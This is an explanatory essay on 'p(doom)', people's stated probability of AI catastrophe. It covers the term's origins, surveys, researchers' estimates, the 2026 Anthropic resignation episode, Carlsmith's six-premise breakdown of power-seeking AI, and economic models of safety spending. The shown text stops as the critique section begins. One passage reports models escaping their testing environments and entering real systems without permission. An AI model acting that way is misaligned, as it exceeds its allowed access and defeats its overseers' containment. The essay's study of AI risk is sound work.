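# How single-number risk estimates reshaped public and policy debate on AI dangers

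## What p(doom) is and how it reached the public

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation imitates probability theory, where P(A) stands for the probability of an event A. People who worry about AI have shared these estimates with each other since about 2009. Newspapers began reporting them in 2023, when well-known researchers started giving theirs in interviews. The idea reached a far larger audience in September 2026, after a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic wrote on the social network X that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. By then, people were debating not only AI itself but also whether a single number is a sensible way to talk about this kind of danger.

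### What the number means

P(doom) is a subjective probability, which means a degree of belief written as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Some other probabilities can be calculated by counting past cases. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* recounts how John Graunt, a London merchant, used the city's parish death records in 1662 to work out that roughly 36 of every 100 children born there died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. AI has never caused human extinction, and nobody would be left to record it if it did, so p(doom) can't be calculated this way.

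People meet degrees of belief in weather forecasts and sports betting. *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how to check them. Of ten things to which a good forecaster gives a 70% chance, about seven should happen. The "rationalists" who gather on LessWrong, a loose movement devoted to better reasoning, hold that one can put such numbers on any possible future event. Textbooks explain what the numbers mean through bets. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability should think $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it occurs. Neither method works for extinction, because it can't happen ten times and nobody would be left to collect on the bet. A p(doom) is a measure of how strongly someone believes something, and whether people can also learn anything about AI from it depends on how that person arrived at it.

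The "doom" in p(doom) is less clearly defined than the "p". The LessWrong post *Disambiguating Doom* distinguishes several possible meanings, including the death of billions, human extinction, and the loss of much of the future's potential value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers both human extinction and a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, calls a disaster catastrophic when it strikes about a tenth of the world's people, and existential only when humanity can never recover from it. Its existential cases include a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, which everyone might survive. Someone who counts such a regime as doom will give a higher number than someone who counts only extinction, even if they agree on everything about AI.

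A complete estimate therefore names an event and a deadline, and usually a condition as well. For example: "There is a 20% probability that AI will have killed all humans by 2100, if someone builds superintelligence by 2050." Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The "if" makes the figure a conditional probability, the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. To drop the condition, the speaker has to say how likely the condition is. Suppose the same speaker thinks superintelligence by 2050 is a coin toss, and puts the risk of extinction by AI without it at 1%. The overall figure is then

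0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.105,

or about 10%. One person with one settled view can truthfully answer "20%" or "10%", depending on how a journalist words the question. Most of the figures that follow came to the public without a condition, several came without a deadline, and in one prominent case the event was that things would go "really, really badly".

### From a forum comment to a published table

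The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that a sceptical programmer named Tim Tyler left on LessWrong on 25 May 2009, under a post called "This Failing Earth" by the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Tyler wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suspected that some of them did it for attention. Tyler pointed out that people listened when the astronomer Martin Rees put a probability of 0.5 near the front of his book *Our Final Century*, and wrote, "Doom sells." The comment was about the end of the world in general, not AI in particular. Critics made the same complaint, almost word for word, seventeen years later.

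For about a decade the term stayed within a small circle, where people used it half in jest. Some people there also gave estimates about AI in particular. In 2011 LessWrong published a written interview with Shane Legg, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Asked for the probability of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, Legg answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. His estimate was tied to an event, a deadline and a condition, and most later estimates lacked at least one of these. But its range was too wide for a newspaper headline.

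Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, helped make single-number risk estimates respectable. A table in his book *The Precipice* (2020) gives his best estimates of the chance that each of a dozen or so dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He puts the chance at 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and comets, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. The largest entry is 1 in 10, for AI that does not share human aims, and the total for all causes is 1 in 6. Ord warned readers to treat the entries as orders of magnitude that could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of about 3% to 30%.

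People remembered the numbers better than the caveat. A line on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives Ord's estimate as "a 16% total chance of extinction by 2020". The date is obviously a slip and should be a century later. A less obvious error is the word "extinction", since Ord's 1 in 6 covers every existential catastrophe, including those that leave people alive. The limited evidence suggests that the book was influential. A commenter under the essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* remembers a "vague sense" that people in the field had accepted Ord's framing and begun to give their own numbers, but admits to not knowing how common this was.

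### "Half of AI researchers"

Ord was only one philosopher, but a survey of machine-learning researchers produced the figure that made p(doom) look like a professional consensus. AI Impacts, a small research group in California, ran the survey in the summer of 2022. It wrote to 4,271 people who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 738 (about 17%) replied. It asked two random groups of respondents different questions, neither of which set a deadline. The first group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, and its median answer was 5%. The second group answered a narrower question, about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10%.

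The second figure cannot be right if the first one is, because extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than extinction by AI from any cause. AI Impacts pointed this out in its own write-up. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The gap might be noise, or it might come from the well-known tendency to find a detailed story more plausible than a vague one. The public heard mainly about the higher median, though a careful reader would have reported both.

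Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin spread a survey estimate of extinction risk from AI to the public. They had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group known for criticising social media. In March 2023 they gave a talk, *The AI Dilemma*, which circulated widely as a video. On one slide, they stated that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI. Later that month, they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari published a *New York Times* essay that began by asking whether readers would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone on board. They then cited a survey of over 700 top academics and researchers, half of whom, they said, had given a 10% or greater chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI.

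The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went back to the survey that April and found that 162 people had answered the question behind the 10%. A median of 10% means that about half of them, some 81 people, gave that figure or a higher one. The line was therefore based on a real result, but it changed that result in three ways. It gave the number of respondents as "over 700" instead of 162. It described conference authors, who include many students, as top academics and the researchers behind leading companies. In the slide, though not in the essay, it also left out disempowerment and mentioned only extinction. None of this shows that the other respondents would have answered differently, and a random subset is a good way to sample opinion. But the claim about "half of AI researchers" rested on the answers of about 81 people, from among the one in six who had replied to the survey.

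### The year of the named estimate

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, between the talk and the essay, and the model persuaded many sceptics that AI was moving fast. Over the following months, journalists began asking researchers for their own estimates, and researchers provided them.

The clearest case of what happened next is the coverage of Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend). In a podcast that spring, Christiano gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) put the range in its headline on 3 May. On the same day, an *Independent* headline put the chance of AI ending in "doom" at 50%. Both reports were accurate. A few days earlier, Christiano had published separate estimates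 for three outcomes: 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having somehow irreversibly messed up its future in that time. Readers who saw only one of the headlines would have come away with a figure that differed from the other by a factor of about three, and wouldn't have learned that the list existed.

That week Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks and who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. His estimate of 10 to 20% became one of the most quoted. In July Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, gave the Australian broadcaster ABC an estimate of about 20% and explained part of his reasoning. He saw an even chance of human-level AI within a decade and, given such AI, a better than even chance that the systems or the people using them would turn the technology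 against humanity at scale. Those two probabilities multiply to at least 25%, so Bengio must have taken other considerations into account to reach 20%. Newspaper readers rarely got even that much of the reasoning behind an estimate.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published an influential one-sentence statement that gave no numerical estimate of the risk. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #14*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, that CNN and *The New York Times* led with extinction and that "no one laughed" when a reporter raised the matter at the White House. Two months earlier, a question there about AI killing everyone had drawn laughter.

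Signatories to the statement had to agree that AI belonged on a list with two dangers that governments already took seriously, but they did not have to agree on how likely disaster was. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a p(doom) above 80% later that year. Some other signatories would surely have refused to endorse even a tenth of that figure. A statement with a percentage would have needed either an absurdly wide range or far fewer signatories. Extinction reached the front pages in 2023 both with and without a probability attached.

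In December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, the *New York Times* technology columnist Kevin Roose explained p(doom) to general readers in an article headlined "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". His examples included estimates from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (10 to 25%); Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (15%); and Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for a few days during Altman's absence (5 to 50%). Khan, a regulator with no background in machine learning, had given a number when asked. Roose also suggested that the exact figure mattered less than showing that one had thought seriously about the risk. Within a year, the rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard had named its record label p(doom).

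Executives were then routinely asked for their number. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. This was the top of the range in Roose's article, so he may have become more worried or merely rounded. He did not specify an outcome that anyone could later check, and he set no deadline. In a lecture at Oxford in May 2026, Amodei's fellow Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark spoke of "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet" instead of giving a percentage, according to NDTV.

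### September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models had escaped their testing environments and entered real computer systems without permission (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press). In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

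On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a language model), announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) set out the argument in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but argued that it could not withstand the pressure of the race. Researchers saw the hazard, in Coxon's account, and carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also objected to private companies making this decision alone. Coxon added that people in the industry believed AI "could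 kill us all by the end of the decade", that they said so more openly in private than to the press, and that none of this was a marketing stunt.

The percentage came from a reply by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. The passages of the thread that newspapers quoted contain none. "Jacob is correct here", Hubinger wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger's personal estimate was ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. A colleague, Samuel Marks, who said he was speaking for himself, added that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could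 kill all humans* (2026) has the longest extracts from all three.

Hubinger's figure was more complete than most. It specified an event (the death of all humans) and a deadline (ten years), and because it was unconditional, it already accounted for the chance that nobody builds dangerous AI in time. The "greater than" sign made it a lower limit. It did not specify how the deaths would happen. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, noted that Hubinger had not explained this, though he had called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about systems that might soon improve themselves.

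Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views by the end of the week, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The Associated Press wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but the number of people reached is almost certainly smaller than the number of views, since one person can view a post many times.

Editors built their headlines on the reply. Hubinger had introduced his estimate with "I personally think", but Fox Business' typical headline, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, presented it as a fact about AI. Tom's Hardware ran *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, with the subheading "Just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds". Some coverage also changed the deadline. Coxon had written of the end of the decade (2030), and Hubinger of the next decade (to 2036). Axios reported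 that all three researchers had warned of destruction "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, an essay that attacks the figure, accidentally restated it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". Compressing ten years of risk into four makes the claim a good deal more alarming.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, tried to explain where a 10% could come from by citing the 2022 AI Impacts survey. The article gave both medians and remarked that the 10% for loss of control was close to Hubinger's number. But the two numbers describe different risks. The survey question had no deadline and included disempowerment that leaves people alive, whereas Hubinger was talking about everyone being dead by about 2036. Someone who answered 10% to the survey question might well give Hubinger's outcome 1%.

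Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains to lay readers that p(doom) is shorthand for a best guess and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, she notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over it. She also quotes Hinton, the most cited source of such numbers, who said that anyone who estimates probabilities like that "is really just making a wild guess". The article still left readers with no way to decide what to do with the 10%. Axios editors called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but argued that members of Congress should hear them anyway.

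Axios wrote that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be a way of expressing enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but that in ordinary life almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It illustrated the public's reading of the number by asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe.

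This analogy improves on the aeroplane in the 2023 essay in two ways. The warning comes from the person in charge of safety rather than from half the engineers, and it concerns the next generation of aircraft, which matches Hubinger's distinction between present and future models. Neither version captures the kind of probability Hubinger gave. Aviation engineers can measure the risk of a crash because aircraft have flown many millions of times, so an airline passenger who hears "one in ten" hears a measurement, whereas Hubinger had no comparable record to base his number on. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) centres its complaint on this difference. It argues that most people outside the field, including journalists, assume a percentage from Anthropic's head of alignment science is an expert estimate, though no field has a record of predicting such events.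 The analogy works better for the other half of Hubinger's post, where he says there is no plan yet. A safety chief is well placed to know this, and listeners can find it disturbing without understanding probability.

Some people took the statement as an admission of guilt. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport wrote that representatives of an American company had announced that they were building what they believed was a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. Newport does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, so he considered the 10% much better evidence about Anthropic than about AI. According to Axios, many people saw the post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion, as either a communications blunder or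 calculated fear marketing.

### What was new

The number was not new. Ord had published an estimate of 1 in 10 for AI six years earlier, though it covered a full century, and Amodei, who has far more authority over what Anthropic does, had said 25% a year before. The warning was not new either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four comparable exits or mass statements since 2023 and compares their reach. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, with a very similar message, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days.

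Lichtenberg's first explanation is that staff still at the company agreed with the person who had left. This seems right and probably matters more than the percentage. A company can dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled, but that is harder when the head of the relevant team agrees with the employee on the record and, as Stanciuc stresses, unprompted. Hubinger's "kill all humans" within ten years is also blunter than Amodei's "really, really badly", which leaves readers more room to imagine a milder outcome.

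The second explanation is that the audience had changed. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue. By September 2026, Lichtenberg notes, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who already resented the industry had a reason to pass on bad news about it, and American politicians of both parties responded within about two days. The timing fits, but Sharma's resignation had little effect even though it came just as opinion on data centres was turning. People who dislike their electricity bills also don't necessarily fear extinction.

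Lichtenberg raises a less flattering possibility, taken from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. In an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, and they then repeat it to others. A cascade can start from something as arbitrary as which accounts happened to share a post first, and it can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. On this account, the 110 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more right than Leike. They are not evidence of the power of numbers either, because Coxon's post drew the views and the percentage was in Hubinger's reply. Hubinger's figure did give editors something short to print, and everyone else something definite to attack or defend.

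In October, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream", nearly three years after Roose had introduced it to readers of *The New York Times*. Harford described giving a p(doom) as making up a number because there are too many real considerations to hold in one's head. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety without knowing how worried he ought to be, and that he thought the stakes high enough to try to find out. He already thought the effort worthwhile because, if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

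## The case for stating a number

Gowers could do that calculation only because he had a percentage to multiply. If Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician who founded the institute, had told him only that the risk was "serious" and that mathematicians might make it "a bit less serious", Gowers would have had nothing to calculate. The more careful defenders of p(doom) think a guess is more useful as a number than in words, because other people can tell what it means and reason from it, though they do not claim that anyone's figure is accurate.

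### What "a serious possibility" meant

The best-known evidence that words convey probability poorly comes from American intelligence. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 article for the CIA's in-house journal, concerns an official estimate of March 1951 on whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. The board that drafted the estimate, which included Kent, concluded that an attack was "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean a much lower probability.

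Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, even though they had gone over the text together and approved it. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the board had really agreed on any of the others. A misled reader can ask what the writer meant, as the chairman did, but the board members had no reason to ask one another because they thought they agreed. The 2023 statement on extinction risk drew so many signatures largely because its wording also left room for different readings, though there the vagueness was useful.

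Kent's remedy was a table that tied five phrases to ranges of odds. He had first tried eleven phrases, but the evidence did not justify such fine distinctions. In the final version, "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant about 75%, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision, and the table never became official. A colleague's survey, reported in David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions.

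Even a standard vocabulary can make an unlikely catastrophe sound less serious than it is. On Kent's table, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade becomes "AI will almost certainly not kill everyone within a decade". Both statements express the same odds, but few people would react to them in the same way. Kent himself remarked in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, and that a reader who sees the word "improbable" will probably take it too lightly.

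Kent's views only partly support publishing a p(doom), however. He held that some questions allow no odds at all, and that for these an analyst should write only "possible", with no adjective. He also complained about customers who would not accept this answer and who asked what the analysts were paid for. His office once had to produce figures for how a foreign power might divide a future nuclear stockpile among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts printed a warning in red across the tables themselves in case someone separated the numbers from the caveats, a safeguard nobody has found for numbers in headlines.

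In *The Precipice*, Ord applied the argument against vagueness to existential risk. His table puts the existential risk from AI at a hundred times that from nuclear war. Most people would call both dangers "serious," which hides this difference. Ord admits that his figures could be off by a factor of three, but even if the AI figure is three times too high and the nuclear figure three times too low, the AI risk is still about eleven times as large. Much larger errors could reverse the ranking.

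### Taking an estimate apart

Readers can learn what Ord believes from his 1 in 10, but not where someone who believes 1 in 100 disagrees with him. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to let readers locate such disagreements in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split one route to disaster into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six premises hold.

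| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would gain it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build AI that would not seek power in unintended ways than AI that would, but that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
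| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He explains the probability he assigns to each premise, so critics can challenge specific parts of his reasoning. For example, he puts the fifth premise at only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the world might well respond effectively to a shock of that size.

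Changing one premise changes the total in proportion. A reader who doubles the third premise to 80%, perhaps from less faith in safety testing, gets 10.3%. One who has watched the AI agents of 2026 and considers the first premise settled gets 7.9%. Someone who expects governments to impose strict controls after a trillion-dollar disaster might cut the fifth premise to 10%, which lowers the total to 1.3%. Raising the last premise to certainty only brings the total to 5.4%. The two premises at 40% leave the most room for disagreement, and a reader who is sure of both gets 32%. Two people who start with "5%" and "1%" can discover that they disagree about how governments behave after disasters, a question on which there is at least some historical evidence.

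Carlsmith had little confidence in the result. The answer ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used optimistic and pessimistic values for all the premises, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He did not update the six original probabilities, so readers could not tell which premise he had changed his mind about.

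Carlsmith also warned that the method itself can lower the estimate. People are reluctant to call any single step 99% likely, so the more steps an argument has, the smaller the product tends to be. Ten premises at a confident-sounding 80% each give 11%, and twenty give about 1%. Forecasters also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, many of the safeguards people now count on must have failed, and a forecaster in 2021 may not allow for that. Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for other routes by which AI might seize power, and he leaves out disasters in which people use AI to seize it.

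As a check, he redid the estimate with three premises and got 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since he already knew the first answer and was used to thinking in six steps. A shorter argument also isn't necessarily fairer, because it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the figure down differently, and their version shows why the parts can matter more than the total. They use four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and that, if they are not, they go wrong later and nobody can correct them (p₄). Doom can come by either of the last two routes, so

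p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Someone with no idea how likely any of these are might set all four probabilities at 50%, which gives a p(doom) of 19%. Someone else might be certain that such AI is coming but put the chance of a takeover at 30%, of misalignment at 30% and of later failure at 50%, which gives 20%. An interviewer who asked both for their p(doom) would conclude that they agreed, even though the second person has good reason to work on keeping humans in charge of decisions, while the first might reasonably begin by finding out whether the technology will arrive at all.

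### When a low probability is enough

An estimate that runs from 1% to 40% can still be useful for making decisions, depending on how large a risk people are prepared to ignore. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher who helped to run Cambridge's research centres on existential risk and on AI, was answering a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms.

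Price borrows part of the argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that sensible institutions set their standards of proof according to how much harm a mistake would do. An emergency department treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because sending one real case home is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. With extinction, wrongly dismissing the danger is by far the worse error, so Price thinks the heavier burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss it. He recommends that the same community work on both extinction risk and AI's present harms, and he does not conclude that anyone should ban AI.

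Price uses commercial aviation to illustrate how low an acceptable risk would have to be (he also cites the odds that NASA's managers and engineers gave for the space shuttle). With roughly 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, about one flight in ten million ends in a serious accident. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the species. The comparison is loose, since a risk per flight is not the same sort of quantity as a risk per century, and it isn't obvious what counts as one "flight" of AI. But Carlsmith's 5% is half a million times higher, and even the bottom of his range is far above the limit. In that sense, the argument holds without a precise p(doom), as long as there is some assurance that the true figure is not minute.

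Price also responds to the objection that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He argues that AI differs from ordinary risk management only in degree. The engineers who warned about the shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers routinely use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement. They have no alternative when they must make a choice, because doing nothing is one of the options.

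Gowers multiplies 0.1% by the world's eight billion people, which is about the simplest way to get from a probability to a decision. The calculation works only if "0.1%" means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by one part in a thousand would save only about 800,000 expected lives. The calculation does not depend on p(doom), since going from 50% to 49.9% saves as many expected lives as going from 1% to 0.9%. It does require an estimate of how much difference mathematicians can make, which Gowers leaves as an "if".

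The level of risk matters more for what Gowers feels obliged to do. He admits that he avoided the subject partly because he feared being convinced. If he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he asks, could he look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it? He might not have faced that question so directly if the risk had only been described as "serious".

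### How much to spend, and whether to build

A calculation in expected lives leaves out costs, which economists have tried to add. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American government agencies use when deciding on safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per head of about $85,000. Jones counts only people who are already alive.

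To find out how much of its income a country should spend, he multiplies three numbers: the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk, and the value of life measured in years of consumption. For the first he supposes that 1% more spending would lower the risk by 0.01% of itself, an effectiveness of 0.01. For the second he takes 1%. For the third he divides $10 million by average yearly consumption of $56,000, which gives about 180. The result is

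0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

This is the ratio of safety spending to consumption, which is small enough to be roughly the share of national income as well. In the full model, Jones assumes more optimistically that spending can eliminate at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would eliminate a quarter of the risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. If the risk is 0.5%, the share falls to 8.3%, and if it is 0.1%, the best policy is to spend nothing.

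Growiec and Prettner consider whether to build the technology at all. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between a world that grows at 1.75% a year and one in which AI takes over economic decisions. If the AI is aligned, growth jumps to 30% a year, and if it isn't, everyone dies immediately. With a discount rate of 3% and their preferred degree of risk aversion, the planner should choose AI only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%.

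This limit is low because well-being in the model approaches a ceiling as people get richer. The paper's results imply that people start with about 47,000 times the consumption they need to subsist, which already puts them at 99.5% of the ceiling. Explosive growth can add only the last 0.5%, while extinction takes away everything. If people started at 100 times subsistence, the same formula would put the limit at about 6%. The limit depends even more on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

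| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest extinction risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001% |
| 1.5 (preferred) | 0.28% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 10% should therefore refuse to build the technology if the coefficient is 1.5 and go ahead if it is 1. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1 because it fits most studies of individual behavior, but they concede that applying such a value to the survival of the species is "uncharted territory". Using an earlier model, Jones also found that quite large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced ordinary mortality. In all these models, how people value wealth and long life can matter as much as p(doom).

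Jones's result depends more directly on guesswork. The value of a life is a standard official figure, but he supports the 1% risk by noting that surveyed AI researchers gave medians of 5% or 10%, so his conclusion rests partly on the same kind of estimate that it helps to make respectable. The effect of spending is a bigger problem, because nobody knows how much a billion dollars of safety research would reduce the risk. The 0.01 in his short calculation is a deliberately cautious guess, and the corresponding figure in his full model is about 0.28. This difference accounts for much of the gap between spending 1.8% and 15.8% of GDP.

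To account for the uncertainty, Jones ran ten million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and varying the other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about two-thirds of the runs, the best policy was to spend at least 1%, and in the rest it was almost always to spend nothing. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, and running more simulations would not make those ranges better founded. Still, the exercise shows that one need not believe in a 10% p(doom) to think the world spends too little. In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of the paper, Judith Chevalier (2025) called the paper's central conclusion seemingly "incontrovertible" given the experts' forecasts, though she pointed out that Jones does not say who would do the spending.

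Such models also make an assumption that no range of percentages covers. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that they assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without accounting for its incentives to help or harm them. Carlsmith's breakdown at least has a separate entry for whether misaligned systems would cause such harm, whereas Growiec and Prettner's planning problem treats misalignment and extinction as the same event.

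### Pascal's mugging

If a big enough loss justifies action at a low probability, it may seem that anyone can justify anything by describing a big enough loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and says he will use magic powers to kill a quadrillion people if you refuse. You think there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. The expected number of deaths is then a thousand, which surely outweighs the loss of a wallet, and if you still hesitate, he can raise the number of victims. Someone who reasons like this about technology would have to forbid nearly all of it.

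Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry about his principle but thinks it irrelevant to AI risk, where the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". The mugger needs a quadrillion victims to make up for odds of one in a trillion, but for someone who believes Carlsmith's 5%, the people now alive are enough to justify action, without counting future generations. In Jones's model, with his other inputs unchanged, spending stops being worthwhile once the risk falls below about a quarter of 1%, because the loss he counts is large but finite.

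This is a good answer to the charge that concern about AI depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. It is weaker as a general defence, because a mugger who learns the argument can claim that the chance is 10%. Unlike the mugger, Hubinger works on the problem and may have reasons for his figure that deserve some trust. Price concedes this when he writes that any practical response will have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern.

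## The case that the number is too unreliable for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that any such expertise exists for governments to rely on. They accept that people in the field know a great deal about AI, but argue that this knowledge doesn't yield a probability of extinction, so a policy based on one is based on a guess. Small errors in the guess could matter a great deal. In Jones's model, the best policy is heavy spending if the risk is 1% and no spending if it is 0.1%.

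### Three ways to defend a probability

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can count past cases, calculate from a theory, or appeal to personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI.

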